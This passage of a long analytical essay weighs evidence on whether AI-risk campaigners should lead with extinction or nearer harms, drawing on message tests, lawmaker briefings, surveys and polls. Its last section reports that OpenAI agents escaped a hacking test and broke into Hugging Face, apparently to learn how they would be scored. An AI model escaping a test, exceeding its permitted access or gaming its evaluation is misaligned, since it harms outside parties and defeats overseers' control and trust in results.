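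The petition is more informative in principle because signing is an action, even if it takes only a click. But the essay gives only the overall share who signed, so we can't tell which harm persuaded them. If the lab kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people. With groups that size and a quarter of people signing, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least eight or nine percentage points between two harms.

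Some readers may be suspicious that the message about environmental harms did best, because the lab's founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and the lab's donors include the Climate Emergency Fund. Random assignment and preregistration rule out many ways of getting a convenient result, but they can't rule out that the text about the environment was better written than the one about extinction.

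Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment, the leading theme, in the British one. These results may not conflict, because the American test had no environmental theme. The British trial did not cover harm to children, the other leading theme in the American test.

The tests also measured different things. In the American researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Such a person might choose the message about jobs as the most compelling of four and then do nothing. That choice would raise the message's MaxDiff score, but the message might not do as well in a trial where people were asked what they would do after reading it.

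The British score is unlikely to be due to a lack of concern about jobs. In a King's College London survey described in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, most people in every group questioned wanted the government to guarantee retraining for anyone who loses a job to AI, and to fund it by taxing the companies responsible.

### Has the fear of losing control faded?

Critics of extinction messages sometimes add that years of warnings have failed to persuade the public, but two accounts of public concern contradict each other. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on Seismic's survey and has two Seismic employees among its authors, describes concern as steady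 at around 60%.

The steady figure is more credible. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, and a single round of interviews can't measure a change over two years. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll with a different question and sample. Seismic's researchers also had a strong reason to report a collapse in concern, because it would have been the best evidence in their paper that warnings of extinction don't work. They mention mixed results from other polls, including some in which concern about AI harms in general had declined, but they don't mention a halving. Both accounts predate the alarming events of summer 2026.

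Answers also depend on whether the pollster brings up AI. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. Only 9% named AI, while 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. People can honestly say they are concerned about losing control of AI when asked but rarely think about it otherwise, so steady concern can coexist with almost no mobilisation.

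### Near-term messages that calm fears of takeover

Trippenbach and his co-authors hope that people who start out concerned about jobs or children will end up supporting rules against catastrophe too. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates from an American communications research organisation, recommends near-term messages for a different purpose. It advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, to add that AI is not conscious, and to stress that people are involved at every stage. It then recommends giving concrete examples of biased systems harming particular communities, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because of past over-policing. The guide says one benefit is that people's "existential fears" recede and they concentrate on what they can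 control.

The research behind the guide involved 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on a short message before answering questions, while a control group read nothing. The FrameWorks Institute could therefore compare each message with no message, which the MaxDiff test could not do. But every message was about what AI is and how it becomes biased, so the experiments don't show whether bias moves people more than extinction does. They also measured understanding and policy support, not action.

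The evidence that existential fears receded comes from much smaller samples. In a pilot survey of 250 people, 21% said that a short definition had changed their understanding of AI, and the two best definitions reduced their focus on AI as a conscious being. In the institute's interviews and six group discussions with 36 people, participants who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured to read that it has no consciousness. The argument for existential risk, however, depends on what AI systems can do and what they pursue, not on whether they are conscious.

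The discussions nevertheless raise the possibility that a message about present harms might make people care less about extinction, particularly if it tells them that humans are in control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not address this, though they found that reading about extinction did not make participants care less about present harms. Campaigners who want concern about bias to grow into concern about catastrophe would be unwise to copy the guide's message that humans are in control.

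### From the rankings to the advice

The advice not to lead with extinction depends on more than the rankings. Someone who gives it has to accept all of the following:

1. Extinction moves fewer people to act than nearer harms do.
2. Answers in a survey predict what people do outside it.
3. Safety measures need public pressure to pass.
4. Rules won by talking about nearer harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
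5. Advocates lose nothing important by mentioning extinction later, or never.

In both the American and British tests, messages about extinction moved the average person least. The tests are less informative about sceptics, because the published American results break respondents down by age, sex and vote but not by their view of the forecasts, and the essay's account of the British trial doesn't give that breakdown either. A near-term message might win over people who doubt the forecasts, or it might only give people who already want regulation an easier reason to act.

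*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* looks beyond surveys to compare a protest with a petition. In February 2026, about 300 people in London joined the largest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But marching takes more effort than signing, and the townspeople had a nearby project that they could realistically block.

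The march, too, mixed extinction with other concerns. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and some marchers came because of concerns about labour, art or democracy. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people. Among petitions, the one for SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, is a closer comparison. More than 7,000 people signed it, though its organisers could recruit from all of California.

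Averages also hide the people a young movement needs most. A message that turns one person in 100 into an organiser but doesn't move the other 99 would do terribly in a MaxDiff test, but it might be more useful to a campaign than a message that all 100 find mildly compelling. Figures in *Pull the plug*, a news report carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, suggest that warnings of extinction can work this way. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups reached 681 in the week of September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. There had been about 100 sign-ups a week after the news about rogue AI agents earlier in the summer. The figures appear to be PauseAI's own, and Coxon's warning followed weeks of bad news, so we can't attribute the whole jump to it.

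Seismic also used 15 questions about divisive subjects to sort its respondents in five countries into 20 groups. It recommended two groups whose members are worried about AI and take civic action more often than most. In one of them, the World Guardians, 60% think there is too little regulation of AI. The message test used a different sample and gives no scores for either group, so we can't tell from it whether a message about extinction would move these unusually active people.

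### Would the support carry over?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* says mobilising people around everyday harms is necessary, because lobbies and institutions decide the issues that voters ignore. Several recent laws count against this. California and New York adopted rules for developers of the most advanced AI models without a mass movement about jobs or children. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Illinois followed in July 2026, almost unanimously, with a law that adds yearly independent audits. But the essay notes that none of the three states requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model. Public pressure may matter more for strict rules like that one, which companies have more reason to fight. The essay exempts private persuasion from its advice, and praises campaigners who have won over members of Parliament by talking about extinction.

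Even strong public pressure helps with catastrophic risk only if people demand remedies that also apply to that risk. The table lists remedies that campaigns or researchers have proposed for nearer harms. The last column is inferred from what each remedy does.

| Nearer harm | Possible remedy | Would it help to control a dangerous frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits, parental controls | No |
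| Chatbots that harm children | Testing before release, independent audits, liability | Yes, if the rules cover the same models and dangers |
| Lost jobs | Retraining, a tax on companies that replace workers | Hardly |
| Data centres that strain water and power supplies | Blocking local projects | Only if less gets built overall |
| Biased decisions | Transparency notices, more regulation of the industry | Partly, by giving regulators experience |

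Messages about job losses did best in the American test, but the usual remedies for lost jobs do almost nothing to prevent catastrophe. Opposition to data centres has a similar limitation. The essay counts more than 800 local groups in 49 American states that oppose them, mostly because of water, electricity bills and noise. A developer could satisfy many of these groups by moving the project or paying for its own power supply, without making the models trained there any safer.

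Child safety looks more promising. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British girl, and the public argument shifted from bad content to the way companies design their platforms. The resulting Online Safety Act is a precedent for a narrow harm leading to a far broader law. The government has since extended it to AI chatbots, and it has survived a repeal petition with over half a million signatures. The law still deals mainly with content and online services, however, and a rule about testing models for dangerous abilities would be a much larger extension.

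A Social Change Lab writer wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom facial recognition software had misidentified, became a rallying point for campaigners against the technology. But such campaigns stayed local, dealt with specific harms, and did not grow into a movement about the wider risks of AI.

The advocates of leading with nearer harms concede much of this. Trippenbach and his co-authors warn that their strategy could stall at symbolic measures such as age restrictions, and the LessWrong essay calls the step to rules for frontier models unproven and "the claim most worth testing". Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving some people a message about children and others a message about extinction, then asking everyone to sign the same petition for safety testing of frontier models. If the message about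 children still drew more signatures, the case that concern about nearer harms carries over to frontier models would be much stronger. The British petition doesn't test this, because it asked for AI regulation in general.

### What leaving out the main reason could cost

A campaigner who fears extinction above all but talks in public only about children is hiding the main reason for the campaign, and opponents can accurately say so. Hiding it would also make accusations like David Sacks's about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" easier to believe. MaxDiff tests can't measure this damage, because respondents never learn who is behind a message or why.

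The objection is much weaker against campaigners who mention extinction after nearer harms than against those who leave it out. The title of the LessWrong essay recommends only a different first sentence, and Trippenbach and his co-authors want campaigners to present each nearer harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules. Many people sincerely care about both kinds of harm, and an advocate who supports testing both to protect children and to prevent human extinction isn't deceiving anyone by mentioning children first.

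The strategy's advice on storytelling is harder to defend. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains that people overestimate how common a harm is when they can easily recall an example, then recommends vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners who follow this advice know that they will probably leave their audience with an exaggerated idea of the danger. Sceptics have long accused people who warn about AI of exaggerating, and such a campaign would support that accusation.

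## Emails and briefings to legislators

Messages about extinction did worst when researchers tested them on the public, but legislators vote on safety measures, and a message that fails to persuade most voters might still persuade a legislator in a private meeting. An American experiment compared different emails to legislators, but none mentioned extinction. A British lobbying campaign mentioned extinction in the first sentence of its message but tried no other message, so neither source shows whether extinction persuades legislators better than other arguments do.

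### What made state legislators click

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories get policymakers' attention as effectively as expert information does. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, each pairing one of three kinds of content with one of two framings.

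The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, background on the think tank and a link to its website. The framing was either economic, with an emphasis on technological competition, or ethical. Schiff and Schiff mention one story about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, which campaigners against facial recognition had also used. The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted it as engagement when somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

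Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. These are relative increases. If 5% of control offices had engaged (an invented figure), 6.4% would have engaged with the expert information and 6.7% with the story. With roughly 2,400 offices for each kind of content, that 0.3-point gap could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that stories work better than facts. It does suggest that facts have no great advantage, even on a technical subject.

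The ethical and economic framings did equally well with legislators of either party. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because policymakers often discuss AI as a source of innovation. They could still have missed a modest difference. In the invented example, each framing went to about 3,650 offices, and chance could hide a real difference of about one percentage point.

The experiment measured attention, not support for any bill, because a click takes a second and the person clicking may be an assistant, or a legislator looking for arguments against regulation. It also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, and neither framing was about extinction, so it can't test Kasirzadeh's suggestion that practical lawmakers grow wary of what sounds like science fiction. The same design would suit that test well, since researchers could replace the story about Williams with one about an AI system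 escaping control and keep the rest of the email the same.

Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI law engaged more, and so did legislatures with more staff and money. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma for advocates, because the legislatures that most need outside information are the least able to use it.

### "Nobody will add their name"

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. Of these, 126 were for parliamentarians and 14 were for staff alone. About 42% of the sample were members of the House of Commons, 35% of the House of Lords, and the rest of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

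ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a statement of three short paragraphs:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.
- Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

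The group showed the statement to some MPs and staff, who all warned that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had supported the statement.

The people who predicted that nobody would sign worked in Parliament, and they were plainly wrong, though a single signature would have been enough to refute them. Advocates need to know whether the word reduces the number of signatures, and ControlAI can't tell, because it showed everyone the same statement. A version that mentioned only national security might have attracted 60 supporters or 200.

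Even if ControlAI had shown each parliamentarian one of two versions at random, it would have learned little from 140 briefings. With 70 people in each group and about half of them signing, the signing rates would have had to differ by around 24 percentage points for ControlAI to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The statement is also milder than its first sentence suggests. The word "extinction" appears once, in a report of what other people have said, and a parliamentarian can accept that report as accurate without sharing their forecast. Someone who cares only about national security, or who wants the government to keep its promise, could also sign. Signing does publicly associate a politician with the subject, which García Martínez says early supporters saw as a risk.

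### Borrowed authority

Part of the campaign's success may come from who delivers the message. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises against telling a politician that AI poses an extinction risk, because the politician will ask "How so?" and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she shows lawmakers the 2023 expert statement and lets them read the list of signatories. Some are surprised or uncomfortable to find the heads of the AI companies on it.

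Others suspect that those executives are hyping their products to attract investment. García Martínez replies that the warnings also come from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and from employees who gave up company shares to do so. If doubters oppose safety measures because they distrust the people giving the warning, a list that includes independent scientists should help. But that effect would come from who is speaking, and the word "extinction" may have had little to do with it.

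García Martínez also heard several doubts that sceptics express in print. One assistant said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, which is a version of the checkpoints argument. Others doubted that anyone could manage such a technology when governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She has answers to all of these, but she doesn't report how many of the doubters signed, or whether any became less willing to support ordinary safeguards. Her figures therefore don't distinguish sceptics who were merely unconvinced from those whom the briefing put off the whole subject.

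Another parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now mentions practical steps earlier in the conversation. The Oxford experiment on fear and hope is consistent with this approach, since readers of the hopeful article were more convinced that regulation would work.

### How fast support grew

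Members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group, later compared the campaign with eight others in an assessment that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Although the assessment comes from outside ControlAI, they acknowledge that it is not independent, because some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer and belong to it, and ControlAI commented on the draft.

By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories. The assessment ranks it among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, with about three staff working on Parliament and no contacts there at the start. The ranking depends on whom one counts. Only 93 of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Counting MPs alone gives a less flattering comparison:

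| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

ControlAI still did well for a tiny group with an unfamiliar cause. The People's Pledge could appeal to MPs who already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had well over 100 staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. But none of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison can't show whether a different message about AI would have recruited more people.

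The share of parliamentarians who signed after a meeting rose from one in three in May 2025 to 48.5% a year later. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and that once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing their colleagues. She also mentions two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI. Some politicians may therefore have come to a briefing about extinction because they were concerned about deepfakes, a near-term harm.

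Many of the signatories can't have been persuaded by a briefing. The 48.5% figure excludes everyone who signed without a meeting or before it began. If the campaign held about 160 meetings with one politician each, roughly 78 people signed after a meeting, and the other 47 signed for some other reason. The assessment attributes five to ten signatures to emails from the public. Perhaps many of the others signed because their colleagues had.

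### From signatures to votes

Support for the statement has led to some action in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties put their names to a cybersecurity bill amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The assessment describes the grounds for such an order as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. When campaigners went beyond the statement and sought a legal power, they defined the danger much as SB 1047 had, in terms that don't require anyone to believe in extinction risk.

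At most 11 of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed the statement, about a quarter, put their names to the amendment. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment when the assessment appeared, and the British government has still not introduced its promised bill on the most powerful AI systems. Ministers control most legislation, and the assessment found that they held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

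*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports null effects from four field experiments on lobbying in two American state legislatures, which is further reason for caution. A campaigner who counts only the people who agreed may overestimate how many minds she changed, though none of this shows that ControlAI's briefings failed.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Zelizer described a better way to check whether briefings change legislators' positions. While working for a caucus in a Southern state, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. He briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills. On average, about 19 legislators were briefed on each bill and 56 were not, so he could compare the two groups' positions. ControlAI has no comparison group because it wanted to brief everyone it could.

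### Shared worries, different remedies

Surveys can reach officials who would never accept a 45-minute briefing, but few answer. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report a survey that followed the email experiment in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They wrote to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices replied, fewer than 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

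Of these legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. When asked to choose between two statements, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern, rather than that its benefits are tremendous and its risks not too hard to address. Legislators with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer the survey, so these percentages may be too high, and the differences between the parties are more informative.

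*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
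| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | Prefer formal regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 | The government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2023 | The government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% |

Among the state legislators, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried but disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Hatz and colleagues found the same thing among local officials, whose party affected their views on policy more than their expectations of what AI would do. Most officials expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). A Republican official would find little in a message about those harms that she doesn't already believe, and she might still oppose the regulation.

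Solution aversion doesn't fit these results well, because it would have led Republican officials to play down the harms, and most of them didn't. Perhaps people doubt a problem only once someone attaches a particular remedy to it, as Campbell and Kay did in their experiments, whereas these surveys asked about harms and policies separately.

Support for regulation among Republican officials rose by 25 points in one year. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to the year 2100. The share expecting it to be good fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% a year later, while the share expecting it to be bad rose from 35% to 55%. The events of that year seem to have moved Republican officials much further than either framing moved anyone in the email experiment, though survey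 answers and clicks are hard to compare.

Neither survey's main results include a question about extinction, and both surveys predate the arguments over SB 1047 and the incidents of 2026. More recent evidence comes from politicians' public statements. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September 2026, members of Congress from both parties were floating proposals as concern grew that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws call AI agents' recent hacking of companies a "warning shot" and warn that models "going rogue" could endanger digital infrastructure and other essential systems. The statement mixes the two frames by using recent events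 as evidence of a catastrophic danger. The sponsors had supported strict rules before the incidents, so their statement shows how committed legislators argue but not what persuades other legislators.

### When a present harm sounds theoretical

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four debates in which states passed AI rules. In Idaho in 2019, legislators considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters said such software could introduce racial bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called this "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system, which the software might replace, was already unfair.

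In 2024, NetChoice made almost the same complaint about mass casualties from AI. Critics can evidently call a bill speculative even when it addresses a near-term harm.

The bill's Republican sponsor then switched from arguing about bias to arguing for transparency, saying that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill passed unanimously. But legislators had also removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and kept only the requirement to give the public access to information about it. As with SB 53, the justification and the duties changed together, and either could explain the wider support.

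In Illinois, a 2019 bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews and to get their consent passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a bill about discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021, while a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support the next year. The facial recognition bill was strict, and all six academics who gave evidence on it were in favour.

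Jacobson and colleagues conclude that parties cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one they already fight about. This could favour some messages about catastrophe, since both parties have old positions on race and labour but not on losing control of AI. That would fit García Martínez's experience in Britain, where she found that a politician's background and interests mattered more than party. But the advantage for such messages is only a conjecture, and the four American cases are all bills that passed. Parties can also form positions quickly once a subject becomes prominent, as they did in Washington in 2025.

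### Counting only people alive today

Some advocates of spending to prevent extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A legislator who has to justify a budget to today's voters may find that unconvincing. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify such spending without this appeal.

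Shulman and Thornley are answering longtermists, people particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. One well-known longtermist argument is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They object that this argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't accept such a policy, so a democratic government can't follow it. Shulman and Thornley instead propose the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply in areas such as road safety.

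Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together:

1. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next 100 years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
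2. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. That gives the average American about a 1% risk of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
3. They assume that a package of precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, and 0.00055 × 330 million is 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
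4. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest value, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade, so they discount it at 7% a year. $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ is about $646 billion.

They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. It passes even if the government counts only the benefit to Americans alive today, which is about 80% of the total, or $517 billion. Under less cautious assumptions, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

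The obvious weak point is the 0.1 in the third step, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, which they call a low bar. The package would break even at about 0.06 percentage points, so it would still pass if the assumption were somewhat too high, but not if it were ten times too high.

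AI is also a small part of the package. Most of the money would go on pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. By their method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. How hard that is depends on how large one thinks the danger from AI is:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade | Share of that risk the $10 billion must remove |
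|---|---|
| 1% (close to Ord's estimate) | about 0.15% |
| 0.1% | about 1.5% |
| 0.01% | about 15% |
| 0.001% | more than all of it |

Someone who thinks the danger ten times smaller than Ord does should still find the spending easy to justify, but someone who thinks it a thousand times smaller should not. Shulman and Thornley have removed the premise about future generations and kept the forecast, which they call the most speculative of the three. Their argument should therefore appeal to a legislator who thinks AI could be dangerous and cares mainly about her own constituents. It has much less to offer one who thinks the whole scenario is science fiction. (Ord's 10% also includes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of their future but survive, and the calculation treats those as mass deaths.)

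Pandemic precautions are easier to defend to a sceptic than AI safety measures, because pandemics the size of COVID-19 have happened about once a century and AI has no record of comparable disasters. The case for pandemic precautions therefore doesn't depend on predicting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that.

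Longtermists can reply that someone can value future people highly and still think that governments may demand only limited sacrifices from the living. That is fair, but it leaves open how much an official should spend, which a cost-benefit test would settle. The test may not persuade politicians, however. A civil servant may approve a safety programme because the benefit exceeds the cost by $246 billion, but it is hard to imagine a member of Parliament repeating that figure to a constituent. García Martínez tells advocates to use arguments that politicians can easily remember and repeat.

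## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: opinion before and after

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Until then, advocates who warned of losing control of AI had mostly had to rely on hypothetical examples.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI reported that it had found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that neither company knew about the attack at first. An independent investigation published on 26 August by the research organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. The damage was far from catastrophic,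 but the agents had done something that sceptics often call far-fetched.

### Two rounds of focus groups

The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk that summer. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part.

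Engagious planned to start with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, then introduce catastrophic risks, and finally make the case for regulation. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The table lists these policies, with a second column inferred from what each one does.

| Policy | Could it have helped with the break-in? |
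|---|---|
| The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks | Perhaps not, since the agents escaped during a test |
| AI companies must report worrying incidents | It would not have prevented the attack, but others could have learned from it sooner |
| Companies must have a "kill switch" for a crisis | Only once somebody had noticed the attack |
| Stronger export controls on AI chips | No |
| States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing | It depends on the law |
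| Citizens get more say over data centres | No |

People can want a say over a data centre next door without fearing extinction, so support for that policy is unsurprising. Support for testing, incident reporting and the kill switch is more informative, because spillover would reduce support for those measures.

The first script was less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. It told participants to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July seemed real after the change.

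Distrust would explain why the executives did so badly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A break-in by OpenAI's own agents is harder to dismiss as an advertisement.

The second script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Kasirzadeh had suggested that lawmakers grow wary of what sounds like science fiction, but Engagious thought the films gave people a familiar reference point. Perhaps the association does less damage when the speaker raises it first and then describes a real event.

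Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" after hearing about present problems and future risks. In both rounds they were more receptive to specific policies than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. This resembles solution aversion, except that they seem to have disliked the general label more than the remedies. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

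Both rounds took place after the break-in, so comparing them does not show how it changed opinion. Engagious changed the script between rounds in several ways. It removed the executives, acknowledged science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber", which had not worked, with the argument that it is dehumanising. The firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and the August groups may have been easier to persuade. Focus groups are also small, and one horrified participant can influence everyone else in the room. The memo gives no group sizes or scores, so readers cannot tell how large the "sizable" effect was.

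The memo names no client or funder either. It reads like advice to a campaign for regulation, since it recommends a "compelling narrative" for safety rules and calls the arguments in an opposing script weak. Whoever paid for the research may have wanted that result.

A proper test would not be difficult. Researchers could give some conservatives the executives' warning and others the account of the break-in, keep the rest of the script the same, and ask everyone about the same policies. With just under 400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in support.

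### Support was high before July

Polls that repeat a question can show whether opinion changed, but not why. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2 to +7 points, so the change could easily be due to chance. The second survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, so it measured opinion before the public could have known what had happened.

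(The centre's spring press release puts the share among independents at 72%, while its later report gives 61% for both surveys. Anyone who compared the press release with the summer figures would find an 11-point fall that probably never happened.)

Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did change between the two surveys, rising from 49% to 61%. Public opinion on AI can evidently move by 12 points in four months without a rogue agent causing the change.

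Support for regulation had less room to rise. When YouGov (2026) asked in the spring, 75% of Americans wanted AI regulated more and 4% wanted it regulated less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), even among those who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little, though the sample included only about 90 such people.

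### What changed by the autumn

Several pollsters repeated questions after the break-in. The table draws on *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group; YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*; the Quinnipiac survey; and the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times.

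| Question | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI is among the top five priorities for the president and Congress | Navigator Research | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026) | 16% (September), 21% (October) |
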